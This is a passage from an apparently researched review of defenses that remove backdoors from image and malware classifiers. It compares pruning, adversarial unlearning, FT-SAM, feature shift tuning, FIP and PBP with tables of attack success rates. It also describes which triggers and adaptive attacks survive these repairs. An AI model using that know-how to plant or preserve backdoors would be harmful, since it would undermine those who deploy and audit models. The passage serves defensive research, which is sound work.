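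| SSBA | 97.86% (92.88%) | 0.02% (40.58%) | 40.57% (89.84%) | 9.54% (85.27%) |

Pruning for SSBA reduced accuracy by 52 points. The probe might have selected too many neurons, but more likely, many of them were used for both tasks. Transport recovered most of the accuracy, though the full method still reduced it by 7.6 points on SSBA.

The full method succeeded in all 16 combinations of attacks and datasets, with success defined as an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss below 10 points. On average, it lowered ASR by 93.66 points and accuracy by 2.97 points. ANP succeeded in 10 of the 16, RNP in 7, I-BAU in 5 and channel Lipschitz pruning, the only other method that used no data, in 2. The criterion is generous, since WaNet on CIFAR-10 counted as removed even though the attack still worked 10.93% of the time after the repair. Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.8 worked on BadNets, but a defender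 without any data can't check whether the chosen value has ruined the network.

### Searching for the trigger and training against it

The other use of unlearning starts from inputs. Earlier methods such as Neural Cleanse reconstruct a possible trigger for each class separately and then train the network to ignore suspicious ones. This is slow when there are many classes, and it assumes that the attacker targets only a few of them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search and the repair in one problem:

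min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C*, of *H*(δ, θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ)

The inner step searches for a perturbation δ, no larger than *C*, that makes the network misclassify the *n* clean images. The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. A single δ must work on all the images, as a fixed trigger would, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses a separate perturbation for each image. Because the defender doesn't know the target class, the search raises the loss on the correct labels without targeting a particular wrong class.

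A defender could alternate between finding δ and training against it. When Zeng and colleagues did this 20 times on a BadNets network, using an existing technique to find the perturbations, ASR fell slowly and erratically and varied widely between runs. One reason is that the search stops before it has found the worst δ, while the weight update treats δ as if it were the worst. Their method, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), also estimates how δ would shift if the weights changed. The resulting gradient, called the implicit hypergradient, is

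∇ = ∂*H*/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂*H*/∂δ

The first term is the ordinary update for a fixed δ. The second term is zero when small changes to δ no longer raise the loss, so it matters only if the search for δ stops before reaching that point.

An example with one weight θ and a single-number perturbation δ shows how the correction helps. Let *H* = θδ − δ²/2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, which gives a loss of θ²/2, so the correct gradient at θ = 2 is 2. If the search stops at δ = 1, the first term, ∂*H*/∂θ = δ, is only 1. The worst δ changes at the same rate as θ, so dδ/dθ = 1, and ∂*H*/∂δ = θ − δ = 1. The second term is the product of these two derivatives, so it adds the missing 1. In a real network, I-BAU can only approximate this correction.

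Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a simplified VGG convolutional network, with 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of seven single-target attacks from at least 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%, and accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. On German traffic signs, it reduced the ASR of the same attacks to between 0.22% and 5.11%, and accuracy rose slightly. They treat an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to guessing, but the ordinary mistakes of a network with 83% accuracy would produce an ASR of only about 2%.

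I-BAU's clearest advantages were that it was fast and needed little data. On CIFAR-10, it took about seven seconds on average to bring ASR below 20%, compared with 45 for fine-pruning and 385 for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of one Trojan trigger from 99.96% to 4.00%, while accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse failed to remove that backdoor. I-BAU also worked against seven triggers with seven different targets at once, reducing average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 12.96%, though accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

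### Training on mistakes that both networks share

A single δ is a poor model of an attack that generates a new trigger for each image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, let the perturbation vary between images, but train against only some of the resulting mistakes. They keep a frozen copy of the backdoored network and compare its predictions with those of the network under repair. Suppose the image shows a dog and the search has found a perturbation that fools the network under repair:

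| Frozen backdoored network | Network under repair | Shared mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Airplane | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | No |
| Airplane | Cat | No |

If the attacker's trigger works on both the frozen network and the repaired one, both classify the triggered image as the target class. Every such image is therefore a shared mistake, provided the trigger is small enough for the search to find. Training against the other two kinds would reduce accuracy without weakening the backdoor.

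The search has two goals for each image: to raise the classification loss of both networks and to keep their predictions similar. The repair then minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus

*L*_shared = −log(1 − *p*(ỹ))

where ỹ is the frozen network's wrong prediction and *p*(ỹ) is the probability that the network under repair gives to the same class. If *p*(ỹ) is 0.9, this loss is 2.30, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 0.11. The loss term doesn't require the correct answer, only that the network stop making the same mistake.

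Wei and colleagues tested I-BAU and their own method, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), on BackdoorBench. The TSBD paper also reports results for I-BAU on that benchmark. The accuracy and ASR before repair match to two decimal places in the two papers, so the backdoored networks were very probably the same. In both papers, the defender had 5% clean data. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent.

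| Attack | No repair | I-BAU, run by Wei and colleagues | I-BAU, run for the TSBD paper | SAU | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 13.99 | 50.53 | 6.14 | 2.61 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 63.36 | 27.08 | 1.27 | 1.94 |
| LF | 99.28 | 21.83 | 44.96 | 4.18 | 2.64 |
| SIG | 98.27 | 1.28 | 3.68 | 1.67 | 1.27 |

I-BAU's results in the two later tests differ by more than 20 points on three of the five attacks, and neither test's results are consistently better. On BadNets, the two tests gave similar results, and Zeng and colleagues had found the method stable over repeated runs. On harder attacks, a single run is evidently a poor guide to I-BAU's performance. SAU's results may vary as well, so its margin over I-BAU is more convincing than its small differences from TSBD.

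SAU lowered accuracy by two to three points on BadNets, Blended and LF. The trigger also still caused errors after the repair, although it rarely led to the target class. The repaired network sent only 6.14% of Blended images to the target class, but it classified just 64.89% correctly, compared with 90.96% of clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAU lowered the ASR of Blended to 0.06%, yet the network recognized only 25.27% of triggered images and 50.30% of clean ones. SAU's loss allows these errors on triggered images because any change of prediction satisfies it.

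SAU removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny-ImageNet. It limited the change to any pixel value to 0.2. On the same scale, WaNet's largest change to an image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet trigger was outside the search range, so SAU's mathematical guarantee no longer applied. In the TSBD paper's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, I-BAU also left WaNet with a 75.23% attack success rate. A defender could widen the range but wouldn't know how far, and training against larger perturbations may reduce accuracy more.

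### Using a reconstructed trigger to choose which filters to delete

A reconstructed trigger can also help with pruning. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, assume that the defender has reproduced the attacker's trigger and can add it to every clean image. They calculate the loss for classifying these triggered images under their correct labels:

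*L* = Σᵢ cross-entropy(*f*(*x*ᵢ with the trigger), *y*ᵢ)

If a small change to a filter would greatly reduce this loss, the filter probably contributes to the backdoor. The score for filter *k* is the average size of the gradient over its *n*ₖ weights:

ξₖ = ‖∂*L*/∂θₖ‖₁ / *n*ₖ

For example, a filter whose four gradients are 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.2. The method deletes the filter with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats until clean accuracy falls below a limit or the loss stops improving. It then fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled clean and triggered images. Dunnett and colleagues argue for deleting the high-scoring filters rather than adjusting them by gradient descent because the attack has altered them too much for a few images to correct.

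The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, averaged over five runs. The BPP attack reduces the number of distinct color values in the image. The last two columns show other repairs with 100 images per class.

| Attack | 2 images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class | Fine-tuning, 100 per class | ANP, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.19% | 8.72% | 7.30% | 1.81% | 0.02% |
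| Blended | 31.51% | 8.29% | 3.33% | 96.32% | 3.59% |
| LF | 37.49% | 11.84% | 1.85% | 75.14% | 0.25% |
| BPP | 47.68% | 37.56% | 43.55% | 2.41% | 0.21% |

The gradient method uses the trigger and ANP does not, yet with 100 images per class ANP had a lower ASR on three attacks and about the same ASR on Blended. The gradient method kept more accuracy, 88.9% to 91.8% compared with 85.0% to 86.6%. It classified more triggered images correctly than ANP on Blended (72.03% compared with 60.05%) and LF (89.98% compared with 85.69%), but fewer on BadNets (86.07% compared with 88.31%) and far fewer on BPP (51.19% compared with 79.1%).

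The result on BPP is hard to explain, because the final fine-tuning includes triggered images with correct labels and should have taught the network to classify them correctly. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points at 100 images per class. Fine-tuning on clean images alone removed the same backdoor, so it wasn't especially hard to remove. Deleting the highest-scoring filters may have damaged the network too much for fine-tuning to repair. Even with a good reconstruction of the trigger, a defender still needs a reliable way to use it to remove the backdoor.

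### Choosing a repair by the size of the trigger

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use the reconstruction itself to decide whether erasing a trigger is likely to work. Their method trains only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a layer whose original weights *W* stay fixed:

*W*_new = *W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices, so a rank-8 adapter for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 in *W*.

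To find the target class, the method fits a separate adapter toward each class. It expects the backdoor to have given the network a shortcut to the target class, so that this class needs only a small update that points in much the same direction as the existing weights. With 20% poisoning, it ranked the correct class first in 86.7% of tests. It then searches for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that send clean images to that class:

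min over *m*, *p* of cross-entropy(*f*(*x* ⊙ (1 − *m*) + *p* ⊙ *m*), target) + λ‖*m*‖₁

The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, and the last term keeps the mask small. If the mask is compact, the method stamps the pattern on clean images and trains the adapter to predict their true labels. If the mask is large and diffuse, the method treats the reconstruction as a failure and fine-tunes on clean images instead.

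Arazzi and Nocera report that the reconstructed trigger was compact and removable in about 71% of the settings they evaluated. In the rest, which mostly involved triggers that cover the whole image, the method fell back on clean fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning can work there because such triggers overlap with features that clean images use. LF and Blended are counterexamples, since both alter the whole image but still had ASRs of 78.44% and 96.11% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning in the TSBD paper's tests.

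When the method had identified the target class correctly, the repairs compared as follows:

| Repair | Mean ASR | Median ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 32.6% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| ANP | 32.2% | 9.3% | 76.9% |
| Neural attention distillation | 12.7% | 9.8% | 64.5% |
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| LoRA as Oracle | 19.9% | 9.7% | 78.2% |

Neural attention distillation and I-BAU ran on only two of the four network designs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Both also reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks that had no backdoor, by 20 to 31 points on average. Xu and colleagues also measured I-BAU's harm to clean networks. The adapter method left 36 of 48 clean networks unchanged and reduced the accuracy of the rest by an average of 2.7 points.

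The repair brought ASR to single digits in only 19 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and attack, according to the paper's own breakdown, although its text describes this as the "large majority". BadNets, whose small patch should be the easiest trigger to reconstruct, fell below 10% in 3 of 16 combinations, compared with 7 of 16 for Blended and 9 of 16 for WaNet. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, BadNets still succeeded 74% of the time in one network. A compact reconstruction may therefore activate the backdoor without being the attacker's trigger, and training a network to ignore the reconstruction can leave the attacker's trigger working.

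Clean-label attacks make it hard to know which class to repair. On networks with the Narcissus backdoor, Arazzi and Nocera could reconstruct a compact pattern for every class, covering about 30 to 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels and succeeding about 96% of the time. The true target's pattern was only the sixth smallest of ten in one network and the ninth smallest in another. Classifiers have weaknesses even without a backdoor, and a search for small patterns can find those instead. Repairing all ten classes as a precaution lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 22 points.

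When the target is uncertain, the method repairs each candidate class in turn and keeps the repair that makes the attack fail. With this step, it reduced ASR from 100% to 1.6% on the ResNet-18. But the step relies on the real ASR, which a defender without the trigger can't measure. The experiments also used the real ASR to choose when to stop training, keeping the version with the lowest ASR among those that had lost at most five points of accuracy. Against one trigger designed to evade the method, ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one pass over the data to the next, so a defender who stopped at the wrong time could keep a fully working backdoor.

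## Fine-tuning changed so that backdoor weights move

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images often leaves a backdoor working, possibly because it barely changes the network. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 therefore alter the training so that the weights move further. They neither require a reconstructed trigger nor delete neurons. Three of them brought the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 below 4% in their own tests. A fourth, designed for malware classifiers, had more mixed results.

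### How little ordinary fine-tuning changes

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 with the Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 5% clean data, at the learning rate of the original training. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. In the last convolutional layer, most neurons' weight norms (the square root of the sum of a neuron's squared weights) hardly changed. The norms of neurons involved in the backdoor changed no more than those of the others.

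Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network's already low loss on clean images, which makes the gradients small everywhere. Dormant neurons get no gradient, but in this network even active neurons received too little to change much.

To find which neurons were involved in the backdoor, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed each neuron's activation. In all ten attacks they tried, the neurons whose activations changed most tended to have the largest weight norms. This agrees with the results of magnitude-based neuron pruning, though attacks such as LIRA are probably exceptions here too. A defender can't measure the trigger's effect but can calculate weight norms, so Zhu and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning that changes large weights most.

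### One update of FT-SAM

Their method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It solves

min over *w*, max over ‖*T*⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ, of *L*(*w* + ε)

*L* is the cross-entropy on the clean set, *w* contains the weights, ε is a change to them, and ρ is the budget for that change. *T* is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values |*w*ᵢ|, which makes the budget relative, so a large weight can change more than a small one. Each update has four steps:

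1. Calculate the gradient *g* of the loss at the current weights, on a batch of clean images.
2. Move the weights by ε = ρ · *T*²*g* / ‖*Tg*‖₂, which raises the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient again at *w* + ε.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient: *w*_new = *w* − η · ∇*L*(*w* + ε), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a network has two weights with equally small gradients, and each gradient rises by 1 for every unit increase in its weight. The budget is 0.13 and the learning rate is 0.1.

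| | Large weight | Small weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Perturbation ε | 0.144 | 0.025 |
| Gradient after the perturbation | 0.154 | 0.035 |
| Change under ordinary fine-tuning | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Change under FT-SAM | −0.0154 | −0.0035 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changes both weights by the same tiny amount. FT-SAM changes the small weight 3.5 times as much and the large one 15 times as much, because it takes the gradient at a point where the network fits the clean images less well.

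For a small perturbation budget ρ, the highest loss that a perturbation can cause is approximately *L*(*w*) + ρ‖*Tg*‖₂. FT-SAM therefore penalizes each weight multiplied by its gradient, and training can reduce the penalty by shrinking large weights or by making the loss less sensitive to them. This resembles the gradient penalty in the last step of two-stage backdoor defense, but it also depends on the size of the weights. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, weight norms fell after FT-SAM, especially in the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger.

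The formula does not perturb the weights of a completely dormant neuron, because their gradients are zero. FT-SAM can change these weights only if perturbing earlier layers activates the neuron, which gives the weights a nonzero gradient in step 3.

### FT-SAM on its own and after pruning

Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny-ImageNet, mostly with 10% poisoning, and gave the defender 5% clean data. The table shows average percentages.

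| Repair | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ASR | Tiny-ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.71 | 91.24 | 89.64 | 56.35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.81 | 91.83 | 41.76 | 55.75 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.72 | 92.14 | 21.04 | 48.23 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 30.12 | 90.80 | 14.05 | 42.27 |
| I-BAU | 5.73 | 88.19 | 60.54 | 52.42 |
| FT-SAM | 2.47 | 92.10 | 1.16 | 52.18 |

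After FT-SAM, every attack had an ASR of at most 4.91%, including the Blended backdoor that had survived ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose because the networks with the two clean-label backdoors started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points. Accuracy on the other eight networks fell by half a point on average. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell more, by about four points.

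Zhu and colleagues also used FT-SAM on networks they had already pruned. They pruned inactive neurons, as in fine-pruning, or used adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), and then trained the network further. These are the average ASRs over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, calculated from their results:

| Pruning | No further training | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 43.9% | 2.4% |
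| Inactive neurons | 96.6% | 18.5% | 9.8% |
| ANP | 26.7% | 18.8% | 2.0% |

Pruning inactive neurons helped ordinary fine-tuning but made FT-SAM less effective. One clean-label attack succeeded 33.76% of the time after pruning and FT-SAM, compared with 3.52% after FT-SAM alone. Pruning alone reduced clean accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly weakened the backdoors. The deleted neurons evidently mattered more to the ordinary task than to the attack, contrary to the idea that backdoors rely on neurons with little importance to the ordinary task.

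Ordinary fine-tuning, which a defender might use to recover accuracy after pruning with ANP, sometimes strengthened the backdoor. The attack success rate rose from 26.38% to 63.33% for the LF attack and from 16.18% to 35.46% for SSBA, whereas FT-SAM reduced both to about 4%.

### Pushing the classifier away from its old weights

Fine-tuning can also fail because the attacker poisoned only a small share of the training images, according to *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a linear classifier, the last layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. In tests on ResNet-18, retraining only the classifier could remove backdoors when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned. At lower rates,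 this usually failed, as did fine-tuning the whole network.

They compared the features of clean and triggered images. At 10% poisoning, images with the Blended trigger formed a separate group, so a retrained classifier could assign them to other classes. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the target class. But the poisoning rate can't be the only factor, because Zhu and colleagues also used 10% poisoning, and their Blended backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning.

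If triggered and clean features overlap, the feature extractor has to change. Min and colleagues tried several ways of training the two parts, using four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%:

| Classifier | Feature extractor | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 89.94% | 94.68% |
| Trained further | Frozen | 90.91% | 94.35% |
| Trained further | Trained further | 74.36% | 92.61% |
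| Reset at random, then trained | Trained further | 52.60% | 93.64% |
| Reset at random, then frozen | Trained further | 15.11% | 91.81% |

Freezing a random classifier worked best because the features had to adapt to it, but it cost almost three points of accuracy. Feature shift tuning keeps the classifier trainable and instead penalizes it for returning to its old weights. It resets the classifier at random and minimizes

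*L* + α · ⟨*w*, *w*_orig⟩, with ‖*w*‖₂ = ‖*w*_orig‖₂

Here *w* contains only the classifier's weights, *w*_orig contains their values in the backdoored network, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨*w*, *w*_orig⟩ multiplies corresponding weights and adds the results. If *w*_orig is (3, 4), the inner product is 25 when *w* is also (3, 4), 0 when *w* is (4, −3) and −25 when *w* is (−3, −4). Without the condition on length, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making *w* larger, so the method rescales *w* after every update.

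A classifier with very different weights needs different features to give the same answers. Fine-tuning on clean images trains the feature extractor to produce those features, but not to preserve its response to the trigger.

With 2% clean data and ten passes, feature shift tuning reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 87.81% to 0.52% in 19 tests, all at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. A simplified version of FT-SAM left an average ASR of 22.09% in the same tests. This is weak evidence against the original method, but it suggests that backdoors are harder for it to remove when the poisoning rate is low. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a transformer and 5% clean data, feature shift tuning left an ASR of 0.19% but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

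Min and colleagues also tested an attack that mixes the features of clean and triggered images. Feature shift tuning reduced its ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10. But the attack was designed to evade defenses that look for a separate group of triggered images, and one designed to evade feature shift tuning might do better. Further training can also restore the backdoor after this tuning.

### Looking for a smoother minimum

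In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) found that backdoored networks ended their training at sharper minima than a network trained without a backdoor. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and the researchers measured sharpness by the loss's curvature in its most curved direction. They attribute the difference to backdoored networks having to learn clean and poisoned images at once. Their mathematical argument compares only upper limits on sharpness, so the claim that backdoored networks reach sharper minima rests mainly on the measurements.

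Fisher-information-guided purification (FIP) minimizes

*L* + η_F · Tr(*F*) + (η_r / 2) · Σᵢ *F̄*ᵢᵢ · (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

- Tr(*F*) is the average squared length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability. It is a cheap substitute for the curvature, and lowering it leads to a smoother minimum.
- θ contains the current weights and θ̄ the attacker's.
- *F̄*ᵢᵢ measures how much weight *i* matters for clean images. FIP calculates it once, before training.
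- η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties.

The last term protects clean accuracy. Changing a weight with an importance of 4 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as changing one with an importance of 0.04 by 1. FIP relies on a version of the low-importance idea, because it lets weights move most freely when they matter least for clean images. If a backdoor depended on weights that are important for clean images, this term would protect the backdoor too.

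Karim and colleagues tested the penalties separately. Averaging their results over eight attacks gives an ASR of 1.4% without the protective term and 1.5% with it, but accuracy was 2.7 points lower without it. FIP could therefore remove these backdoors while mostly preserving the weights that matter for clean images. Without the smoothness term, average ASR was 4.6%, so most of the repair didn't depend on that term. Methods without a smoothness penalty can also reach a smoother minimum. On BadNets, FIP reduced the curvature measure from 573.8 to 2.79, and ANP reduced it to 8.42 without such a penalty.

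A faster version changes only the singular values of each layer. Any weight matrix *W* can take the form

*W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which determine how strongly the layer stretches its input along each direction. (Channel Lipschitz pruning uses the largest of these values.) The fast version freezes *U* and *V*. A layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5×5 filters has 819,200 weights but only 256 singular values. Repairing a CIFAR-10 network took 20.8 seconds instead of 91.7, plus about four seconds to calculate the decomposition, and ASR remained about the same.

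In tests of 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues found that FIP lowered the attack success rate by 95.86 points and accuracy by 2.28 points. FT-SAM lowered them by 94.29 and 4.53 points, so FIP's main advantage was that it preserved more accuracy. FIP did worst against an attack that uses a combination of features as its trigger and still succeeded 14.60% of the time.

FT-SAM reduced accuracy much more than in its original tests. A smaller clean set may explain part of this, because the BadNets figures match those Karim and colleagues report for 500 images. But Zhu and colleagues also used 500 images, and their repaired networks averaged 90.38% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the unrepaired ones, so the choice of settings may matter too.

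An attacker who knows about FIP could train the backdoored network to have a smooth minimum from the start. Karim and colleagues tried this with BadNets by adding a smoothness penalty to the attacker's training. The strongest penalty reduced the attack's ASR to 76.04% before any repair. FIP then reduced it to 6.95%, compared with 1.86% for the ordinary attack.

### PBP: a repair for malware classifiers

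A malware classifier labels software as benign or malicious, and an attacker wants it to accept malware that carries the trigger. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested two clean-label attacks on such classifiers. They tested the first, which works for any malware, on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training examples, half of them malicious. They tested the second, which protects only one malware family, on a sample of 149,534 Android apps from the AndroZoo collection, about 90% of which are benign.

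They found that the trigger shifts the activations of backdoor neurons, and that the shift grows from layer to layer. A defender can't see this shift without the trigger, so PBP tries to infer which neurons cause it. It uses batch normalization layers, which record the mean and variance of the activations they receive. Poisoned examples affect these statistics during training. The repair has four steps:

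1. Train a new network from scratch on the clean set, with a penalty for differences between its activation statistics and those of the backdoored network.
2. In each layer, select the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients during this training. These form the mask.
3. Add random noise to the weights of the original backdoored network.
4. Fine-tune that network on the clean set, alternating ordinary training with updates that reverse the gradient for the neurons in the mask.

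The penalty in step 1 is

α · Σₗ ( ‖μₗ − μ̃ₗ‖₂ + ‖σₗ² − σ̃ₗ²‖₂ )

where μₗ and σₗ² are the means and variances in layer *l* of the backdoored network, and the symbols with a tilde are those of the new one. The new network learns the ordinary task at the same time, so neurons with large gradients may serve that task, the backdoor or both. Reversing their gradients in every update would damage clean accuracy, which is why PBP alternates.

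The table gives the range of results over four poisoning rates, from 0.5% to 5%.

| Dataset and clean data | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo, 1% | 82.9–99.0% | 0.7–4.0% | 98.5–98.7% | 91.3–95.7% |
| AndroZoo, 10% | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |
| EMBER, 10% | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | 98.9–99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues claim that attack success rate fell from 100% to almost 0% with 1% of the training data. This is roughly true for the Android apps, where 1% is 983 examples, but accuracy also fell by three to seven points. Calling every app benign would give about 90% accuracy, so 91.3% is a poor result. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to benign software being classified as malware. In the worst case, about another 8% of benign apps would be misclassified this way.

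The EMBER results are harder to interpret because even a network that had never been poisoned accepted 70.19% of the triggered malware. The attacker builds the trigger from features that make software look benign. After PBP, the network accepted only 15–18%, so PBP did more than remove the backdoor. It probably made the classifier more likely to label any software as malware, which would also fit the false alarms. Ordinary fine-tuning and feature shift tuning both left the ASR above 99%.

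Training for another 20 passes with the ordinary loss recovered some accuracy on the Android apps. At 0.5% poisoning, accuracy rose from 96.76% to 98.18%, while ASR rose only from 3.83% to 5.73%.

### What the methods require, and when they overfit

| Method | Learning rate | Clean data tested | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 0.01 | 1–10% | A perturbation budget; two gradients per update |
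| Feature shift tuning | 0.01, or 0.001 for a transformer | 2–5% in the main tests | A penalty strength; a classifier that the defender can separate from the features |
| FIP | 0.0001 for machine translation | As few as 10 images | Two penalty strengths |
| PBP | 0.001 for AndroZoo, 0.004 for EMBER | 1–10% | Batch normalization; a second network trained from scratch |

These learning rates aren't directly comparable because the methods use different training algorithms. Raising the rate alone can move the weights further. In Wu and Wang's tests, this worked well but reduced accuracy considerably. Min and colleagues found that higher learning rates helped only slightly against the Blended attack at low poisoning rates and reduced accuracy too much.

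PBP needs batch normalization to compare activation statistics, so it can't be used on many transformers. The standard code for ANP has a similar restriction. FT-SAM, feature shift tuning and FIP can work without batch normalization, though the results of feature shift tuning depend on the design of the network's last layers. When Nguyen and colleagues applied feature shift tuning to a VGG network whose classifier had more than one layer, the Blended attack still succeeded 24–29% of the time, compared with 5–10% after PBP.

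Moving the weights further also makes overfitting more likely. The original weights were learned from a large training set, and a few clean images may not be enough to find new ones that work equally well. In tests by Karim and colleagues with one clean image per class, FT-SAM reduced a BadNets network's accuracy from 92.96% to 74.10%. FIP reduced it only to 83.82%, probably because it adjusted far fewer numbers and penalized changes to important weights. With 500 images, accuracy was 86.17% after FT-SAM and 89.32% after FIP. A defender can detect overfitting by testing the network on clean images held back from training, but that leaves fewer to train on.

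A small clean set may also lack variety. When Nguyen and colleagues included malware from only three families in the clean set, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% after PBP, and accuracy fell to 91.95%. With about 30 families, ASR was 0.62% and accuracy was 96.27%.

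## Sixteen defenses tested again on larger datasets

Many of the results so far come from small images in ten classes, and from researchers testing their own methods. Abad and colleagues ran 16 published defenses on three datasets of increasing difficulty, using the default settings in each method's code. Neural attention distillation (NAD) did best on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, both NAD and implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) left the networks classifying almost nothing correctly. An earlier study that tuned NAD for ImageNet avoided this loss of accuracy, but several backdoors survived.

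### What 183 papers tested

Before running experiments, Abad and colleagues recorded how 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 had evaluated their defenses. Over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K. (The survey's conclusion contains a stronger claim than its introduction, that 73% used *only* the two small datasets.) None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported running time. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and most didn't discuss what the defense does to a network without a backdoor.

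About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This is hard to reconcile with the survey's introduction, which claims that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them. The count probably includes some weak attempts. For example, Li and colleagues tested NAD by moving the BadNets patch to the middle of the picture, which would presumably count as considering an adaptive attacker.

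### Which attacks and repairs the experiments cover

The experiments used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a single perturbation optimized to mislead a classifier on any image. Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data and also ran the defenses on unpoisoned networks. They completed 2,798 runs, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

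Most of the 16 defenses filter training data, change how the network is trained, or inspect inputs. NAD, I-BAU and BAN are closest to the repairs described here. BAN disturbs neurons to expose a backdoor, much as adversarial neuron pruning does, but Abad and colleagues report results only for its use as a detector, so their tests don't show how well it removes a backdoor. They tested BAN and two other detectors on sets of ten poisoned networks. The detectors generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

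On ImageNet-1K, Narcissus and AdvDoor had attack success rates (ASRs) below 2% even without a defense, so the results there cover only the other three attacks. These two clean-label attacks can alter only images of the target class, which make up about a thousandth of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR before any defense was about 74%, ranging from 43% for WaNet to 99% for AdvDoor. An average ASR of 25% after a repair is therefore a smaller improvement than if every attack had started near 100%.

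### CIFAR-100: NAD keeps more accuracy than I-BAU

On CIFAR-100, NAD left an ASR of about 25%, and clean accuracy on the convolutional networks ranged from the mid-60s to the mid-70s. The table gives percentages averaged over attacks and all four networks.

| Poisoning rate | NAD: ASR | NAD: clean accuracy | I-BAU: ASR | I-BAU: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 68.3 | 0.6 | 39.6 |
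| 0.5 | 32.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 39.4 |
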